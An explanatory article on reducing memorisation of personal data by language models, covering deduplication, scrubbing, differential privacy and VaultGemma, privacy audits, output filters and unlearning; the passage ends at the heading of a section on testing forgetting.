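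MinHash estimates the similarity of two documents from compact fingerprints. A hash function turns each word pair into a random-looking number, always the same number for the same pair, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each notice. These two numbers match if the pair with the smallest number, out of the eight distinct pairs in the two notices, is one of the four they share. The probability of a match is therefore 4/8, which equals the similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers, and the fraction that match estimates the similarity.

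Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens instead of word pairs, and fingerprints of 9,000 numbers in 450 groups of 20. Two documents counted as a possible match if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. For documents with similarity $s$, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that two documents are flagged as a possible match is about 1 in 2,300 at a similarity of 0.5, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. The researchers then compared the possible matches token by token and kept only one document from each group of near-copies.

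Removing duplicate documents does not remove repeats of a phone number within one page. Suppose three websites carry the same choir page, which lists Maren Holt's number beside each of 40 rehearsals. Deleting two of the pages cuts the number's appearances from 120 to 40, but the model still trains on it 40 times in every pass through the data. The exact method would not remove these repeats either, because Lee and colleagues deleted only text that occurred in more than one document. GPT-2 memorised several random strings that were repeated within a single document.

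A developer can instead search for repeats of the personal detail itself. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes a version for emails that deletes headers containing a repeated address but keeps the message.

### How much deduplication helped

Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that were part of a sequence of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

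| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact 50-token repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut the amount of training text the models copied by a factor of 6 to 14, without making them worse at predicting new text. But models trained on deduplicated data were still more likely to copy a passage if the original data had contained duplicates of it, so the cleaning had evidently missed some. The researchers also counted all copied text alike, whether it was a phone number or a stock phrase. They warn that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they say should never be in training data.

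Removing repeats has such a large effect because models output repeated passages disproportionately often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in a model's output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A proportional increase would have been tenfold.

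They also generated a million samples from two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the one trained without exact repeats reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Because these are the same models measured a second time, the result is not independent evidence that deduplication works as well on other data.

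On average, membership inference was close to chance for generated passages that occurred only once in the training data. But when Kandpal and colleagues set the threshold for the best-performing score so that only 0.1% of new text was flagged, it identified 10% of the once-only passages, compared with up to 60% of the heavily repeated ones.

The benefit may be smaller in fine-tuning. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, emails and reviews of healthcare providers. Personal details leaked about in proportion to how often they occurred. At that rate, cutting ten copies to one would reduce leakage tenfold rather than a thousandfold. The two studies differ in training method and kind of text, so it is unclear which difference matters.

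### Near-copies and current practice

Deduplication worked worst on the most repeated text. In a 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues tested the models from Lee and colleagues and found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times, but not of those that had occurred more often. They suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies. If a passage has thousands of copies, many can remain even after most are removed.

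In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much the near-copies that deduplication misses contribute to memorisation. They planted 100-token canaries and altered copies of them in the training data of four models, and used membership inference to measure memorisation. They calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. A copy with half its tokens replaced was still equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19 of an exact copy.

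Researchers searched SlimPajama, a public dataset from which its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They estimated that each passage that still had 1,000 exact copies also had about 3,000 copies that differed by no more than ten edits. Removing exact 50-token repeats would delete many of these, but about 2,500 copies per passage would remain within 20 edits. The researchers deliberately chose extremely common passages. A private person's phone number would rarely have so many copies, but removing exact repeats could also miss the number if it appeared in 30 slightly different notices.

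Paraphrases had much less effect, with each counting for 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. Even this effect was apparently due to their reusing some of the same words. Larger models may behave differently, since none of the four tested had more than about 3 billion parameters. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, affect training increasingly like exact duplicates. But that finding is about how models learn, and does not show that a translated notice makes the original easier to extract.

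Developers still use the methods of 2021, with refinements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing exact copies, finding possible near-copies with MinHash, and checking these by edit distance. The developers of the open model K2-V2 removed about 17% of their documents as exact duplicates and then searched for near-duplicates. According to *K2-V2* (2025), one purpose was to let them choose which text to repeat. Deduplicated training data can therefore still contain deliberate repetition.

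A lot of unplanned repetition also remains. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a collection into lines after removing near-duplicate documents. Only 54.2% of the text was unique, and 11.1% came from lines that occurred more than 20 times.

Part of the problem is that a suffix array for a whole web collection is too expensive, so developers usually split the data into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. Suppose a passage has $C$ copies spread at random over $N$ shards, and the program deletes every copy that has a match in its own shard. A copy survives only if all the others land elsewhere, so the expected share of surviving copies is

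$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 100 shards, a passage with 1,000 copies would almost certainly disappear, but one with ten would keep about nine. A private person's contact details are more likely to have ten copies than 1,000. Wang and colleagues solve this problem by counting copies across the whole collection, but they then keep more copies of rarely repeated text because it is more likely to be useful. This gave them better models, but keeping one copy would be safer for privacy.

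### Scrubbing names and numbers

Scrubbing targets the personal detail itself, so it can work even when the detail occurs only once. Lukas and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. A recogniser, normally a small language model trained on labelled examples, reads each sentence and marks names, phone numbers, addresses and other personal details.
2. The program replaces each marked detail with a placeholder. "To join, ring Maren Holt on 555-0142" becomes "To join, ring NAME on NUMBER".
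3. The developer trains the model on the altered text only.

Placeholders make text less natural, so some developers use realistic substitutes. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, gives a person the same false name throughout one record and picks a new one for the next record, so that nobody can link the two. False names also help when the recogniser misses a real name, because an attacker who extracts it cannot easily tell it from the false ones.

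But recognisers make mistakes. Lukas and colleagues cite one that found 97% of names in clinical records but only 80% of care unit numbers. Suppose a recogniser finds 90% of phone numbers, and Maren Holt's appears in 30 notices. If the recogniser's errors were independent, her number would remain in about three notices, and the chance of it remaining in at least one would be 96%. In practice, a recogniser will probably treat similar notices alike, and so find the number in nearly all of them or almost none.

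Some personal information has no standard form that scrubbing tools can recognise. A description of someone's appearance can identify them without a name, and so can a combination of facts that are harmless separately. Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together identify 63% to 87% of people in the United States.

Researchers tested scrubbing by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without the personal details. They did not count details that the model could produce before fine-tuning.

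| Test | Without scrubbing | With scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personal details extracted | 23% | 0% |
| Blacked-out details correctly filled in | 18% | 0% |
| Correct detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The zeros probably overstate how well scrubbing works, because the researchers used the same recogniser to scrub the data and to look for leaks. If it missed a name in a court case, it would probably also miss that name in the model's output. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leaks.

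Even after scrubbing, someone who already had a case could often use membership inference to tell that the model had trained on it, because most of the text remained. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on patients' notes, removing the names would not necessarily hide whose notes it had used.

Scrubbing also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 9 to 16. But the unscrubbed model's perplexity was 14 when the researchers masked the personal details it generated, so much of the increase seems to come from losing those details rather than from worse language in general.

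Newer recognisers use larger models to find details that depend on context. OpenAI (2026) trained Privacy Filter, a small recogniser, on public text and artificial examples, using a GPT-5 model to label personal data where labels were missing. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean-centred model whose developers used a language model to find personal details and rewrite the sentences around them. It reports that this cut residual personal data from 89.28% to 0.13%. Such a figure is only as reliable as the method used to detect the remaining personal data, as the zeros for GPT-2 show.

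In 2019, the researchers who extracted card numbers from the Enron models tried to find secrets without a list of formats. They trained two models on separate parts of the data and removed sentences to which one model gave a much higher probability than the other did. A secret that occurred in only one part should have stood out, because only one model could have memorised it. The method still missed some secrets, and it cannot work if a secret occurs in both parts, since both models may memorise it.

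### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Cleaning also has side effects on the data that remains. To study these, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, 2025). They then prompted the model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web pages and checked its output for the inserted addresses.

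The researchers first tested what happens when more people's data enters the training set. They built ten datasets, starting with 10% of the addresses and adding another 10% each time, and trained a separate model on each for three passes. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283, about five times as many, from the model trained on all of them.

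People whose addresses were already in the data also became more exposed. In the largest case, researchers extracted about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses after others were added. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses yielded more of the older ones. The comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are not independent, but the pattern is consistent. Part of the increase could come from better guessing, because a model trained on more addresses is also better at composing plausible ones.

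An address can become extractable long after the model trained on it. Borkar and colleagues tested models at intervals during training and found 177 addresses that they could extract only at a later test. When they removed later training text that contained similar names and repeated that stage of training, they could extract only 10 of the 177. A developer who tests a model and then fine-tunes it on new customers' data should therefore test again for leaks of the old data.

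The second experiment imitated deletion requests. The researchers extracted the addresses they could with greedy decoding, deleted them from the dataset, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL on what remained, and repeated the test with the same prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others. They had to delete and retrain four times before the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

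Because two training runs on the same data can give slightly different models, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. The models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses than these five did, so chance alone does not explain the effect. The newly revealed addresses already had low perplexity in the original model, which suggests that they had been close to leaking.

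In the two experiments, both adding and removing data exposed people. Repeated deletions eventually reduced the number of addresses that the prompts could extract to zero, but in the meantime the risk moved to people who had not asked for deletion and whose addresses had seemed safe.

Retraining a model without someone's data can satisfy their deletion request, provided that the developer finds every copy, including near-copies and quotations in other people's messages. It can also make the model more likely to reveal someone else's data, so the developer should test the new model on everyone's remaining data. Deleting only the email addresses that a test extracts is a poor way to protect the rest. If the model does not need email addresses, it would be better to scrub them all.

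The experiments covered only email addresses in small fine-tuning datasets. They show that these effects can happen, but not how often they would affect people whose data is spread through the trillions of tokens used to train a large model.

### A secret that appears only once

Deduplication leaves one copy of a passage, so it does not directly protect a secret that occurs only once. It helps by removing the repeats of a secret that occurs ten or 100 times, since repetition makes extraction much easier. Kandpal and colleagues found that models very rarely reproduced passages with a single copy, but that finding is an average over ordinary web text and is less reassuring for fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues extracted some personal details that occurred only once in their data, and every address in the experiments by Borkar and colleagues had a single copy, although the model trained on it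 several times.

Scrubbing can remove even a single copy of a piece of personal data, but only if the recogniser finds it. A developer can reasonably expect it to find a card number, which has a standard length and a check digit, but not a password or an unusual description of a patient. If the recogniser misses Maren Holt's number and the number appears on only one page, neither scrubbing nor deduplication has protected her. A developer who wants to limit the risk even in that case has to change how the model trains, as differential privacy does.

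## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. Unlike scrubbing, it does not depend on finding the personal data first.

The definition compares training on a dataset $D$ with training on $D'$, the same dataset with one record added or removed. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so each dataset could produce many different models, some more probable than others. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible models,

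$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance, $\delta$. A smaller epsilon means stronger protection. If both numbers were zero, no record could affect the model, so it would learn nothing. Delta has to be tiny, because a program that published one of its $n$ records at random would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of $1/n$. Carlini and colleagues describe an epsilon of 1 and a delta below $1/n$ as typical choices for a strong guarantee.

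The same limit applies to anything people later do with the model, such as sampling text from it. Suppose one patient's record contains a nine-digit insurance number, and a model trained without that record would output the number with a probability of $10^{-9}$, the same as a random guess. At an epsilon of 2, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so training on the record can raise that probability to at most $7.4 \times 10^{-9} + \delta$, which gives an attacker almost no advantage.

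Secrets that are easier to guess get less protection from the same epsilon. A random guess at the last four digits of Maren Holt's phone number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. At an epsilon of 2, training a model on her number can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 1,350. At an epsilon of 8, a common setting in fine-tuning experiments, the limit is about 30%.

The definition also limits membership inference. At an epsilon of 2, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of those inside it. At an epsilon of 8, that limit rises to nearly 100%.

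### Why repeated records weaken the guarantee

These limits assume that the secret occurs in only one record. For a secret in $k$ records, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, cite a standard rule. Epsilon grows to $k\varepsilon$, and delta grows to

$$\delta \cdot \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

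The table applies the rule to the nine-digit insurance number, starting from an epsilon of 2 and a delta of $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

| Records containing the number | Epsilon for the group | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0000000075 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.00000041 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 22 | no limit |

With ten copies, the model could output the number about half the time without breaking the guarantee. With eleven, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Chua and colleagues note that calculations tailored to DP-SGD give tighter limits. None of these limits is a prediction of what a model will do. Deduplication still matters to a developer who uses differential privacy, because cutting ten copies to one restores the limit in the first row of the table.

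The developer must also decide whether to protect each record or each person. In the Enron data that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two records, but one had 5,049. If that sender put a phone number in every signature, protecting each record separately would give the number no meaningful guarantee. Protecting each person would mean that the model came out nearly the same without any of that sender's emails.

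### How DP-SGD limits each example's influence

In ordinary training, a program works out how to adjust each parameter to make a batch of examples more likely. This list of adjustments is the gradient, and one very surprising example can have a large effect on it. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe how DP-SGD changes the procedure:

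1. The program draws a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit $C$, the program shrinks it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every parameter's total. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$.
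5. It updates the model with the noisy total and starts again.

If $g_x$ is the gradient for example $x$ in batch $B$, the noisy total is

$$\tilde{g} = \sum_{x \in B} \frac{g_x}{\max(1, \lVert g_x \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

In a model with only two parameters and a gradient length limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. A random card number will probably produce a long gradient because the model can't predict it, so clipping should shrink its gradient more than that of ordinary text.

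Every update reveals a little about the data, so a calculation called privacy accounting adds up the privacy loss over training. It uses the amount of noise, the number of updates and the chance that an example enters a batch to find epsilon for a chosen delta. Developers can also choose epsilon first and then calculate how much noise they need.

The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share, because their effects add up and can easily exceed the noise. The noise can still hide a secret that appears in only one example. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained this way, with batches of about 518,000 examples and a $\sigma$ of 0.61. One example could move a parameter's total by at most $C$, not much more than the typical noise of $0.61C$. If all the examples pushed the same way, they could move it by up to $518{,}000C$.

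Training with differential privacy needs huge batches. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), advises developers to train a much smaller model with a much larger batch than they would without privacy.

### The 2019 experiment

Carlini and colleagues tried DP-SGD on the small character-level model from their first experiments. They planted one canary in the financial news text and trained each private model for 100 passes. The table leaves out one private model that used a simpler update rule and learned poorly.

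| Training | Loss on new text | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Private, epsilon 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Private, epsilon 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private, epsilon 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private, epsilon 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private, epsilon 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| Private, epsilon 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Not private | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Not private, simpler update rule | 1.86 | 9.5 |

The researchers could extract the canary only from the ordinary model with an exposure of 31. The private models' exposures were all close to chance. Even the highest, 3.2, would come up about 11% of the time for a canary that the model had not memorised, so testing one canary per model isn't enough to distinguish slight memorisation from none. The private models' low exposures were not merely a result of learning less, because the non-private model in the last row predicted new text worse than any of them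 yet had an exposure of 9.5.

In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the loss was about 21% higher than without privacy at an epsilon of 5.26, and 36% higher at 1.21. They give the increase as only 10%, but that figure comes from the model with an epsilon of a billion, which has no meaningful guarantee. Private training was also 10 to 100 times slower, no doubt partly because the program had to handle each example's gradient separately.

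### Can a developer rely on a very large epsilon?

At an epsilon of a billion, the definition allows the model to output the canary every time, yet the canary was impossible to extract. Carlini and colleagues suggest that clipping and a little noise are enough to weaken the signal from a unique secret, even when nobody can prove a useful limit on leakage. Epsilon is also a worst-case figure. The usual calculation allows for an attacker who sees the model after every update, but someone using the finished model sees only the final version. Other researchers had measured actual leakage and found it orders of magnitude below the limit, with the gap growing as epsilon rose.

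The experiment by Mitchell and colleagues gives reason for caution. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model, on the Enron emails, with clipping and noise only 1/256 of the clipping limit. They trained it until it predicted new emails about as well as a model trained without differential privacy. The formal guarantee was close to meaningless, as it was for the last private models of 2019.

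They then audited the model with several kinds of canary. For each kind, they planted 3,000 texts once each in the training data and held back 3,000 more from the same source. They measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each text, and used this to guess which had been planted. With the older kinds, such as random tokens or invented personal details in a fixed sentence, they could not identify 75% of the planted texts without wrongly flagging at least 25% of the others. With a new kind, emails that a language model had written at a high temperature, they could identify 75% while wrongly flagging fewer than 25%.

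The new canaries probably reveal more because they are strange enough to stand out but close enough to normal language for the model to learn. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which memorised random tokens poorly. A developer who used only the older canaries would have concluded that the tiny amount of noise was safe.

Detecting a planted email is much easier than extracting a card number, and the audit also confirmed that a tiny amount of noise greatly reduces memorisation. A huge epsilon is therefore better than no protection. But the 2019 result depends on a single canary per model, a string of random digits, and a different canary might have revealed more. Mitchell and colleagues say that a model must pass an audit to be considered private, but that passing is often not enough, and they recommend also using formal methods such as DP-SGD.

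### VaultGemma, a model trained privately from the start

Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025 as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 27B, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Its guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, as shown in the earlier table.

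The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents or people. The developers split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. They also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a nine-digit number in one of these repeated documents, the limit is 0.0012 (third row of the table), even if the number appeared only once on the web.

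According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million randomly chosen training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some. That is consistent with the guarantee, but because the passages were chosen at random, any model would be unlikely to memorise most of them.

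Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose harder cases in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They used 14,460 passages that each occurred at least five times in the Pile, the public collection used to train GPT-Neo. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

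Those percentages are hard to interpret without a matched comparison. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues had to assume that it included these passages. A model can also complete some text it never trained on, as GPT-2 did with about 6% of the Pile passages in the 2022 study of GPT-Neo. But in one of the new successes, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half. A blind guess would be right about once in $10^{24}$ tries. The model had almost certainly memorised the hash, presumably because it occurred in several training sequences. The guarantee is weak for text repeated in this way.

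### What the privacy cost VaultGemma

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (simple science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
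| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that models trained with differential privacy now perform like ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design and data rather than from private training.

The large gap on general knowledge is to be expected, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one record, whether the record holds a card number or a useful fact. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that privately trained models make up false facts rather than just leaving out the true ones.

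The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 were about recent AI products and related subjects, most of which could not have been in GPT-J's original training data. They gave the model the titles of these articles, asked it to write the text, and used another language model to check each claim against the original article. When the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy, the original articles supported 37.7% of its claims. The share fell to 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. GPT-J scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at an epsilon of 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these subjects.

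Automatic fact-checking makes mistakes, but human checkers found the same pattern. In the better articles, they judged 54% of the ordinary model's claims to be supported, compared with 32% for the private model with an epsilon of 16. Perplexity, the usual measure of how much privacy degrades a model, can fail to reveal this problem. On another set of articles, about science, the private model often had the lower perplexity but made more unsupported claims. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact occurred in the training data, and found that a private model learned it only if it occurred several times.

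### Fine-tuning on private records

A hospital or company can start from a base model trained without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only when it fine-tunes on its own records. Sinha and colleagues point out that this protects only those records. The fine-tuned model may still contain anything the base model had already memorised, so calling it "private" can mislead people.

Fine-tuning data often has a clear owner for each record, so differential privacy can protect all of a person's records together instead of each sequence separately. Chua and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on the Enron emails. One keeps at most $k$ records from each sender and adds enough noise to protect all $k$ together. Keeping more records gives the model more to learn from but requires more noise. The other method draws a batch of senders, averages the gradients from several of each sender's records,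 and clips that average, so a person with 5,000 emails has no more influence on an update than a person with two.

Both methods made the smallest version of GPT-2 worse at predicting text. With up to ten randomly chosen records per sender, the first method gave a perplexity of 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1, compared with 19.5 without noise. The second method did slightly better at an epsilon of 1, with 34.0, but worse at 8, with 29.9.

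Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared private fine-tuning with ways of cleaning the data. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 invented patients, each with a made-up medicine as the secret. Some of these patients appeared once and others up to 64 times. After fine-tuning two open models, they measured the probability each model gave the right medicine when prompted with the start of a patient's record or a question about the patient.

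Scrubbing gave little protection because OpenAI's Privacy Filter removed names and addresses but left the medicines, which are not standard identifiers. The models memorised the medicines about as strongly as they did without scrubbing. DP-SGD with an epsilon of 8 resisted memorisation even when a record appeared 64 times. Epsilon for that group is 512 by the rule for repeated records, so the protection was again far stronger than the guarantee. But the private models were worse at predicting new patients' records than most of the other models.

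The best balance came from having a language model, GPT-5.5, rewrite every record and replace rare details with plausible fictional ones. This also resisted repetition, and the fine-tuned models remained much better at predicting new records. However, the test suited the method, since a made-up medicine is the sort of rare detail GPT-5.5 was told to replace. Rewriting has no formal guarantee and can make the data false. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 replaced the made-up medicine with imatinib, a real leukaemia drug, for a patient whose only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay.

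Artificial text can also leak secrets from the records used to produce it. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a model without differential privacy on emails that included ten copies of each canary, then had it write 100,000 new emails. They fine-tuned a second model on only the new emails and could use it to tell the canaries planted in the original emails from those held back. A hospital that shares artificial records instead of its model therefore reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it.

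### Does text have records to protect?

Brown and colleagues object that differential privacy assumes clear boundaries that most text lacks. Suppose Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. If the protected unit is a person, differential privacy guarantees that the model will reveal little more than if Alice had withheld all her own messages. But the model could still learn about the divorce from Bob's messages. Making each conversation the unit would not help, because Bob and Charlie discuss the divorce in a conversation that does not include Alice.

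They also argue that a secret does not become less sensitive because more people share it. Hundreds of employees may know a company's card number, and more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publishing. Differential privacy protects a secret less with each additional person who writes it down. If VaultGemma's epsilon and delta applied to each person, the limit for a 16-digit card number would pass 100% once 13 people had written it down.

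Brown and colleagues accept that differential privacy protects secrets that stay within one person's text, such as a search history, that real leakage is usually well below the calculated limit, and that training with it is better than training without it. But they object to presenting it as a promise of privacy in general.

The objection is weakest where records match people fairly well, as in a clinic's files. Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting each person is the better choice there. A guarantee can also be useful when the unit it protects does not match the secret's owner. When the Enron employee emailed his wife's social security number, a guarantee for each email would have covered the number, even though she had written nothing herself. The guarantee would have been weaker only if a reply had quoted the message.

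The objection is much harder to answer for web text. Google's developers applied the guarantee to sequences rather than people because they had no clear way to match 13 trillion tokens to people, and they expect the model to learn information that appears in many sequences. That is fine for a fact like the capital of France, but the model shouldn't learn Maren Holt's phone number just because 30 choir notices include it. DP-SGD treats the two alike, so a developer who wants the model to learn only the capital still has to find the phone number and remove it before training.

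## Can memorised data be blocked or removed after training?

Developers must apply deduplication, scrubbing and differential privacy before a model is finished. If a developer later finds that its model has memorised Maren Holt's phone number, it can pursue one of three goals. It can stop the number from reaching users without changing the model. It can change the model's parameters so that they hold less information about the number. Or it can try to produce a model that behaves as if the choir's notice had never been in the training data, which is the goal of unlearning. People call all three "forgetting", but a model can pass a test of one and fail a test of another.

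### Checking output against the training data

The simplest filter compares each finished answer with the training data, discards any match and has the model generate another. This fails if the model gives a memorised passage such a high probability that it produces the passage every time. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, therefore built a filter that works one token at a time. Before the model outputs a token, a program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model selects another.

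Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would be far too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences occur in the data. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the program uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To check a sequence, it looks at the positions the same functions pick. If any bit is 0, the sequence is not in the filter. If all are 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set the same bits. The filter therefore catches every sequence it contains, but occasionally blocks one that was never added. Storing only repeated sequences from the Pile took 1.6 GB, and storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 GB.

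Filters that block only exact matches miss altered copies. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters. With this option on, Copilot correctly stopped when given the start of a famous function. But when Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names in the prompt into French, it wrote the rest of the function with French names, and the filter found no match. Even without altered prompts, some copied code got through because it contained misspellings or different capitalisation. When the researchers counted near-copies by GPT-Neo models as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorised text, though they warn that their similarity measure may count some passages that a person would not call copies.

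A more basic problem for personal data is that a phone number is shorter than ten tokens, so this kind of filter can recognise it only together with the words around it. If a user asks for Maren Holt's number and the model answers "Her number is 555-0142", the filter misses it because the answer contains no ten-token sequence from the choir's notice. A filter that stores only repeated sequences would also miss a number that occurs on a single page.

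The developer could block the number itself, whatever the wording, but would have to keep a record of it. Storing only a hash would hide little, because anyone who obtained the record could test all 10,000 possible endings. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter.

### Training a model to forget

Retraining the model without the notice is the surest way to remove the notice's influence, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request, so most unlearning methods adjust the trained model instead. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve of these methods into three families. The first pushes the model's predictions away from the unwanted text, the second disrupts the model's internal processing of that text, and the third trains the model to reject requests for it.

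Gradient ascent is the most direct method. It runs training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less likely. But a probability can always go lower, so the process has no natural stopping point and can damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake by comparing the current probability of the text, $p_\theta(x)$, with its probability under the original model, $p_0(x)$. It minimises

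$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the brake comes on. With $\beta = 1$, the push against the text falls to about 2% of its initial strength once the probability has dropped to a hundredth of the original. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on text that the model should keep.

Other methods target the parameters tied to the memorised text. In model editing, a researcher measures which parts of the network contribute most to producing a memorised phone number and changes only those, so that the same prefix produces harmless text instead. A related method, representation misdirection (RMU), trains the model so that the unwanted text produces scrambled signals inside the network while other text produces nearly the same signals as before.

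Facts would be much easier to delete if they were stored outside the model's parameters. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model that looks facts up in an external memory, so a developer can delete an entry without retraining. Deleting entries helps only with models built this way, and only with facts that the model has not also stored in its parameters.

### How researchers test forgetting

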